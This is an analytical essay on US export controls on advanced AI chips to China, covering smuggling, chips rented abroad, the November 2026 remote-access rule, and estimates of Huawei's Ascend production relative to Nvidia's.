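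China also matters far more to the allies' economies than the Soviet bloc did. It is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The chairman of SK Hynix said of giving up the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover." China can also retaliate, because it supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and graphite. It has told South Korea not to send American military contractors equipment that relies on Chinese rare earths.

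The third reason is that the allies have no standing body like CoCom, whose decisions applied to every member at once. Washington now negotiates with one government at a time. It announced its restrictions on chipmaking equipment before its partners announced theirs, and Chinese companies stockpiled DUV machines in the meantime. SMIC has since made 7-nanometre chips on such machines, so the delay may have done lasting damage to the embargo.

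All three differences make cooperation harder, but not impossible. The Dutch and Japanese limits on tools have lasted for years, and both Lewis and Miller think they have set China back. Predictions that allied cooperation will break down are based mostly on CoCom's quarrels.

### Whether Washington needs their consent

The opposing case is that allied consent matters less than it did, because American companies supply something that almost every chip factory needs:

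1. Virtually no chip can be made anywhere without some American tool or design software.
2. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington control chips made with them.
3. Foreign companies cannot replace the American technology soon.
4. So foreign companies will obey Washington, whatever their own governments think.

South Korea is good evidence for this argument because its companies cut their exports though no Korean law required it. TSMC also stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of an American rule. Washington has since extended its claims of authority over foreign products. Lind and Mastanduno cite Rhodium Group's reading of the December 2024 rules, under which those claims can cover a controlled product if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, contains a single American chip.

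The third premise also seems sound for now. The European satellite makers could replace an American amplifier with a French one, but they replaced American parts less thoroughly than they advertised. Replacing the American equipment in a leading chip factory would be far harder. Over a decade or more, though, the threat of American controls gives every foreign toolmaker a reason to try.

The conclusion goes too far because Washington has been reluctant to use this power fully. The Biden administration gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to send restricted technology to their factories in China, but not the most advanced kinds. A former official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to its restrictions only "under significant duress", and described the extraterritorial rules as "hammers that you really don't want to use". Reagan used similar legal powers against the Siberian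 pipeline but stopped after five months.

American pressure also works much better on manufacturers than on resellers. TSMC would risk its whole business by defying Washington. A small trading company in Southeast Asia that buys a few hundred servers and sends them to China risks very little, and its owners can start another company. American officials usually need help from local customs officers, police and courts to catch it.

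### Smuggled chips

Lind and Mastanduno cite a press investigation that found $1 billion in Nvidia chips smuggled to China during the second Trump administration. Their article appeared in September 2025, so the smuggling must have taken place within about eight months. The figure includes only the chips journalists could trace, so the true total was probably higher.

The table compares this with other publicly reported flows of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies.

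| Flow | Reported value | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal orders from Chinese companies | Over $5 billion | 2023–24 | Lind and Mastanduno |
| Smuggled chips traced by journalists | $1 billion | At most eight months of 2025 | Lind and Mastanduno |
| Licensed sales to China | $2.4 billion | One quarter of 2026 | Nvidia |
| Restricted chips in foreign data centres that Chinese AI companies use | "Billions of dollars" | Early 2025 to November 2026 | Reuters |

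The smuggling that journalists traced came to at least $1.5 billion a year. Licensed sales in that one quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $9.6 billion, more than six times as much. Smuggling would have matched licensed sales only if journalists had found less than a sixth of it, which is possible because nobody knows what share they found. Smugglers also tend to charge more than Nvidia, so a billion dollars buys fewer chips on the black market.

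Going by these figures, smuggling alone probably gave Chinese companies fewer chips than they would have bought legally. Their demand was also higher than their legal orders, because American rules limited which chips they could order. Smuggling probably did not cover most of their need, which is the previous section's test for whether leakage defeats an embargo.

Small buyers can still get all the chips they need. Lind and Mastanduno describe a *New York Times* investigation which found that more than a dozen state-linked Chinese organisations, some of them under sanctions for helping to modernise the military, had bought restricted chips. They also report that the Chinese military has used such chips for modelling related to nuclear weapons and stealth. A supply of 30,000 smuggled chips is enough for a weapons laboratory that needs 500, but not for a company that wants 100,000 to train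 AI models. The controls are therefore much better at limiting the size of China's AI industry than at keeping chips from its weapons designers, although the military danger is one of the main official reasons for the controls.

Smugglers can also move faster than the officials investigating them. American officials told researchers at CSIS that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, while uncovering what it has done can take years. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, fits this pattern. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American officials began investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia put it on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List 17 months later, in November 2026. Even then, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central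 to Nvidia crisis* (2026), the department cited only a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies in the region were involved in diversion or would be. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

Some leakage happens through design software and contract manufacturing rather than chip smuggling. Students at Tsinghua University's chip school told a researcher that they could easily get American design software through back channels or special licences, and that they then sent advanced designs to TSMC for manufacture.

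### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese AI company can train a model on chips outside China. It can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data and programs over the internet and copy the finished model back. The analyst Emily Weinstein pointed out in 2023 that any Chinese company could use restricted Nvidia chips this way, and that it was "totally legal". American export rules then covered the delivery of chips to China but not the use of chips that stayed outside it.

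TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Megaspeed used this gap to build data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sell the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

The Soviet Union had no comparable option. Its scientists could not run weapons calculations from Moscow on a computer in Paris, so keeping the computer out of the country largely kept its computing power out too.

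Renting gives the embargoing side more control than smuggling does, because the data centre's operator knows who is paying and can cut the customer off. At Serpukhov, British engineers had to live beside the computer to get that kind of control, and the Soviets would still have kept the machine if the engineers had left. A Chinese company that is cut off keeps no hardware, but it keeps every model it has already trained, so the embargoing side can only limit what it does next.

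The United States was slow to regulate the renting of AI chips. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed that cloud companies verify and report their foreign customers' identities. The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips most countries could buy, and did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

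The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also left exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Guidance in May 2026 confirmed that they did, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company.

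### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, following an executive order.) It has three main parts.

The first requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

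The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre can therefore rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H200s without a licence. That is fewer than the 1,000 H100s in Lind and Mastanduno's example of training a language model. (The two chips calculate at the same speed, but the H200 has more memory.)

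Operators might try to stay below the limit at each of many sites, as buyers in the 1990s built clusters from computers that needed no licence. The rule limits this by counting data centres that work as a single system as one. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres. It would struggle to train one large model on all 7,000, because the chips must constantly exchange data during training, but it could easily use them to answer customers' questions with a model it had already trained.

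The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials think the risk of diversion is high. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this part if exporters report the shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. CoCom mostly needed cooperation from countries that made computers, whereas the new rule depends on countries that make no leading AI chips but have the land and electricity to run them.

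The third part makes it harder for Chinese designers to get their chips made abroad. When a customer orders an advanced chip, the foundry must presume it is a restricted AI chip unless evidence shows otherwise. The rule gives designers from restricted countries fewer ways to supply that evidence.

Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China far more than adding one company to the Entity List. This seems right, since a new shell company can replace a listed one, while the rule applies to any data centre that serves restricted customers.

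The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show each user. This exemption is a weak point because the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day, so someone has to check how they are used. Control Data and the American government never agreed on whether such checks were possible for a single Cyber 76 computer. Officials will also review licence applications case by case, so the rule's strictness could depend on who reviews them.

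### A changing aim

The United States has changed its rules several times on which chips China may buy. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and by August it had allowed them again. That December, Trump approved sales of the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast. It is hard to see why the H200 was safe to sell then if the H20 had been too dangerous in April.

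The decisions make more sense as the results of different aims. Officials who want to slow China's AI industry have a reason to block both chips, while those who want Chinese companies to depend on American technology, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued they should, have a reason to allow sales of both. A president who wants better trade terms can block a chip one month and offer it the next, as Trump reportedly did with the H20 to obtain critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno argue that such bargaining undermines the aim of weakening China's military.

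The H200 policy led to large sales. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter of 2026. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company's forecasts no longer included such sales. The rule filed the day before was aimed at data centres outside China, so it does not obviously explain the halt. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Huang, who had resigned earlier that month, returned as chief executive within two weeks, so the halt may not last.

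For most of 2026, Chinese companies could buy H200s under licence at home and rent restricted chips abroad. Since the embargo allowed both, it can hardly have been meant to keep China's AI companies short of computing power.

The November rule suggests the opposite, but officials disagreed about it too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although the bureau normally drafts such rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House overruled it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List but Commerce had not. Asked about the dispute, Trump said, "They both are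 acceptable but they are different views."

CoCom's members argued for decades about which exports to restrict, but they agreed that the Soviet military should not have the fastest computers. Today, officials within the American government disagree about whether to sell China advanced chips at all. A change of personnel could reverse the policy again, and companies know this when they decide where to build data centres.

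China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. China's official account did not mention chip controls (AsiaOne, 2026, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*). Four days later the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so the meeting did not stop Washington from tightening its controls.

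US enforcement of the rule will face a harder test in early 2027. The trade truce between the US and China expires on 10 January, and Trump and Xi expect to discuss an extension at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get licences. The US could still offer to enforce the rule lightly in return for minerals or purchases of farm goods, much as it reportedly traded away the ban on the H20.

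## Whether China can replace what it is denied

Even if suppliers kept all their best AI chips out of China, Chinese companies could still make their own. Soviet industry tried this with computers and stayed years behind, partly because its factories were bad at absorbing the technology they obtained. Lind and Mastanduno think China absorbs technology far better and is already adapting to the controls. Production figures for 2026 provide a first test of that view.

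### China and the Soviet Union compared

Soviet computer factories made what planners ordered, and low-priority customers had to wait. Huawei, by contrast, sells AI chips to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which compete with each other for users. Based on their orders, Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

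Chinese chip designers also compete with each other. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei's rival Cambricon sold about 25,000 units of its main AI chip in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that both companies were likely to gain a much larger share of China's AI servers. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren design AI chips too, but all of these companies need the same scarce memory.

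Soviet engineers often had to work out how a Western machine worked without talking to the people who had built it, whereas Huawei can hire those people. Its research centre for chipmaking equipment has 30,000 employees, many of them recruited from ASML and the American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research. China also trains good engineers at home. The AI company DeepSeek hired only young graduates of Chinese universities, and its R1 model shocked American investors in January 2025.

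Ordinary foreign components are also much easier for China to get than they were for the Soviet Union. A Chinese nuclear weapons institute on the Entity List obtained Intel and Nvidia chips of a kind anyone can order on the online marketplace Taobao. The Soviet memory factory at Yerevan failed largely because its suppliers sent it poor metal, but a Chinese factory with that problem could probably order better metal from abroad.

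China has a long record of absorbing foreign technology. It accounts for 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and supplies 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. It is also a leading producer of telecoms equipment, high-speed trains and commercial drones. The Soviet Union had no comparable success in civilian industry.

### From solar cells to leading-edge chips

The record is impressive, but China built those industries with foreign help that the chip controls now block. Its government required foreign companies that invested in China to share their technology, and its solar firms drew on Australian research and Californian venture capital. ASML can't sell EUV machines to China on any terms, and TSMC can't make AI chips for Huawei.

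Slightly lower performance also matters less for solar cells than for AI chips. Someone with less efficient panels can usually install more of them. An AI company can add chips too, but it then has to power them and keep them exchanging data. The best AI chips also improve so quickly that a chipmaker only four years behind sells a much weaker product.

Huawei's success in telecoms is a closer comparison to AI chips. When it lost access to 7-nanometre chips, it built 5G base stations with 28-nanometre ones, which worked because a base station can use larger chips that need more power. Huawei did without leading-edge chips, which is much easier than learning to make them.

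SMIC is the most direct evidence on absorption. The phone chips it makes for Huawei showed that it can match the density of TSMC's N6 process without EUV machines. But Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of manufacturing to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. SMIC has absorbed the technology far better than the Yerevan factory did, but still uses it less efficiently than TSMC.

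### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's main AI chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions. The 950PR is for the first stage of answering a query, when a model processes the user's text. That stage needs a lot of calculation but does not need fast memory. The 950DT has faster memory, for training models and generating their answers. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR early in the year but did not plan to release the 950DT until the fourth quarter.

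According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 is half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but often good enough for running a model. Tom's Hardware ranks the 950PR higher, between the H100 and the H200, but gives no like-for-like measurement.

The 950 is slower on paper than the Ascend 910C it replaces. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by the former official Chris McGuire, took this as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make good AI chips. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of these dies. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its two dies measure about 400 square millimetres each. The yield formula used earlier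 for phone chips, with the same illustrative 0.3 defects per square centimetre, gives 14 percent good dies at the larger size and 30 percent at the smaller.

Much of Huawei's past output also came from leakage, since TSMC had a part in the 910C. TSMC made about 3 million Ascend dies for a Chinese company that was secretly buying for Huawei, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). RAND estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about a million H100s, far more than any estimate for smuggled chips. A teardown also found South Korean high-bandwidth memory in the 910C.

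These foreign parts may explain why estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ so much. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Ascend chips, possibly counting only those made entirely in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, and Epoch AI estimated about 800,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpiles of foreign parts to run out in 2026, so output after that will be better evidence of what China can make on its own.

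Huawei's Ascend chips seem to be a better substitute for Nvidia's for running models than for training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In April 2026 it released V4, which it had optimised to run on Ascends. DeepSeek's own researchers found that the Ascend 910C delivered 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, less than its specifications suggest.

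Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, but uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. The next system is supposed to link 8,192. Huawei had planned to link 15,488 in the one after that, but in September 2026 it cut the number to 4,096. 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) reports that experts attributed the cut to shortages of production capacity and memory.

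At the same event, Huawei moved up the release of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It now expects to release the chip in the first quarter of 2027, with about twice its predecessor's performance, according to *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026). The chip would then be about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out a little over four years earlier. The release date doesn't indicate how many of the chips Huawei can make.

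### Wafers, memory and lithography machines

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to increase capacity fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month in two years, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000.

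Even the lower capacity figure seems to be enough for the Ascends that Huawei is expected to make. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies. If 30 percent are good, each wafer yields enough for 21 chips, at two dies each. Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026 would require roughly 4,200 wafers a month, a fifth of the lower figure. The true yield is uncertain, and 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* describes a scenario with a yield below 50 percent but gives no measured figure. Huawei's phones and other companies' chips also need SMIC's wafers, so Huawei can't count on using all the remaining capacity for Ascends.

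High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

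These are forecasts. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping some under its own name without saying who made it. China can therefore apparently produce this memory, but not yet in the quantities its AI industry needs. Huawei partly avoids the problem by using slower memory in the 950PR, of a kind that CXMT already makes in large numbers.

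China has made less progress with advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030, which would leave SMIC at roughly 5 nanometres until then. Huawei has set up a toolmaker called SiCarrier in addition to its research centre, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The latest phase of a $50 billion state fund also prioritises lithography machines and chip design software. A working prototype would be a major achievement, but SMIC would need many machines that could run all day without ruining too many chips.

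### China's output as a share of Nvidia's

Comparing total output requires multiplying the number of chips of each type by their performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures performance in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's maximum 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. The table applies this calculation to Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei in 2026. The 910C's 8-bit speed is also an estimate.

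| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.78 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

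Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, averaging 3.9 H100-equivalents each, or 23 million in total. So:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 percent

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but each has less than a sixth of the performance. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent.

The result depends heavily on memory:

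| Assumption about memory in 2026 | Huawei's output | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median estimate | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| No Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 760,000 | 3.3% |
| Chinese memory of both kinds, nothing foreign | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 120,000 | 0.5% |

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That forecast counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, so it leaves out the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's production in 2026. If Huawei keeps making chips with slower memory, like the 950PR, the 1 percent figure is too low.

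SMIC's yield matters little as long as memory limits production, because Huawei would have no memory for the extra dies. If Huawei had all the memory it wanted and 10,000 SMIC wafers a month, it could make about 2.5 million Ascend 950s a year at a 30 percent yield, equivalent to 5.5 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output. A 60 percent yield would double that share to 11 percent, and a 15 percent yield would halve it to under 3 percent.

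The calculation compares only Huawei and Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, all Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, about twice Epoch AI's figure for Huawei. Many of these chips were probably weak, since Cambricon's main chip is equivalent to only a quarter of an H100. America also has other suppliers, including Google, which added 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, while Huawei added 132,000, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Including the other companies would therefore probably not raise China's share much.

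A small share of Nvidia's output can still be a lot of computing power. In December 2025 the largest AI data centre in the world had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On paper, Huawei's production in 2026 could fill three such centres. China can therefore equip some very large projects, but it has far less computing power than American companies to run models for hundreds of millions of users.

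### The lag in years

The lag formula, advantage = 2^(L/d), helps explain why people describe the gap so differently. For SMIC's N+3 process, the lag L is about five years, as Huawei's phone chips showed. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P process, which fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for N+3, an advantage of about 2. The formula then gives a doubling time d of about five years, much longer than in the earlier examples.

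The performance of whole AI chips has grown much faster, because Nvidia also uses more silicon per chip, faster memory and better designs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is about four years behind, so the B300's 6.75-fold advantage implies that performance doubles about every year and a half. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027, and Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The performance gap can therefore widen even if Huawei stays the same number of years behind.

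Tom's Hardware puts the lag at five to ten years but doesn't explain how it measured this. Epoch AI's estimate is easier to check because it matches specific Huawei chips to their Nvidia equivalents.

### Do the controls speed China up?

Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may be accelerating Chinese innovation. They cite Huawei's 2023 phone, DeepSeek's R1 model, and companies that write more efficient software or link many weaker chips. They say SMIC made the Ascend 910B despite the controls, but many of the dies came from TSMC. They also credit SMIC with 5-nanometre chips, but later teardowns found that even its N+3 process falls short of that. R1 is better evidence for their view, though it shows that Chinese engineers can do more with scarce computing power, not that China can make enough chips.

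Lewis relies mainly on history, including the earlier limits on computer exports, and points out that China now ranks third in the world in chip production. That ranking covers all chips, including simple ones that China could develop with little interference. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling China good chips, though not the best, so that Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own. The Wire China reports that Nvidia, which wanted to make those sales, warned the Trump administration that "Huawei production and sales will soar" without them.

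The Council on Foreign Relations relies on the companies' published plans and on estimates of how many chips they can make. McGuire calculated that Huawei would produce about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even if it made twice as many chips as he expected. Huawei apparently did make that many in 2025, but its share still seems to be about 4 percent in 2026. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire also rejected Jensen Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, and the figures support him.

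But a growing gap with Nvidia doesn't show whether the controls are slowing China down or speeding it up. To judge that, it helps to separate the controls on AI chips, which give Chinese chipmakers more customers, from the controls on tools and memory, which limit what they can produce.

There is good evidence that denying China foreign chips shifted demand to Chinese ones. In 2025, when Washington banned the H20, Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold and four new large buyers joined its top five customers. The average price of its main chip rose 26 percent, although part of the rise may reflect the end of a discount for its first big customer. In 2026 Huawei's deputy chairman, Eric Xu, said Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is plausible, since Huawei's expected revenue averages $3 billion a quarter and Nvidia's licensed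 sales were $2.4 billion in its third quarter.

Chinese chipmakers cannot fully meet this demand. Xu said Huawei could not satisfy its customers even in China, and the price of its 950PR chip reportedly rose by about 20 percent. While memory is scarce, new customers push up prices more than output, contrary to Nvidia's warning that Huawei could supply the whole world. The extra revenue can still help Chinese companies build factories and improve their software, so the main benefit to them may come years later.

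Both sides could therefore be right about selling Nvidia chips to China. McGuire estimated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. (Actual sales were far smaller.) Such sales would help Chinese AI companies immediately but also take customers from Huawei and Cambricon. People who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive will want to withhold the chips, while those more worried about Chinese chipmakers in the 2030s may want to sell them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but concludes that they can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts".

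The forecasts also disagree about the trend. McGuire expects Huawei's output to keep falling as a share of Nvidia's through 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory to grow from about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 1 percent in 2028. Nvidia had about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but Epoch AI thinks this could fall to 11 times by 2028. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and a smaller share of Nvidia's 2030 output.
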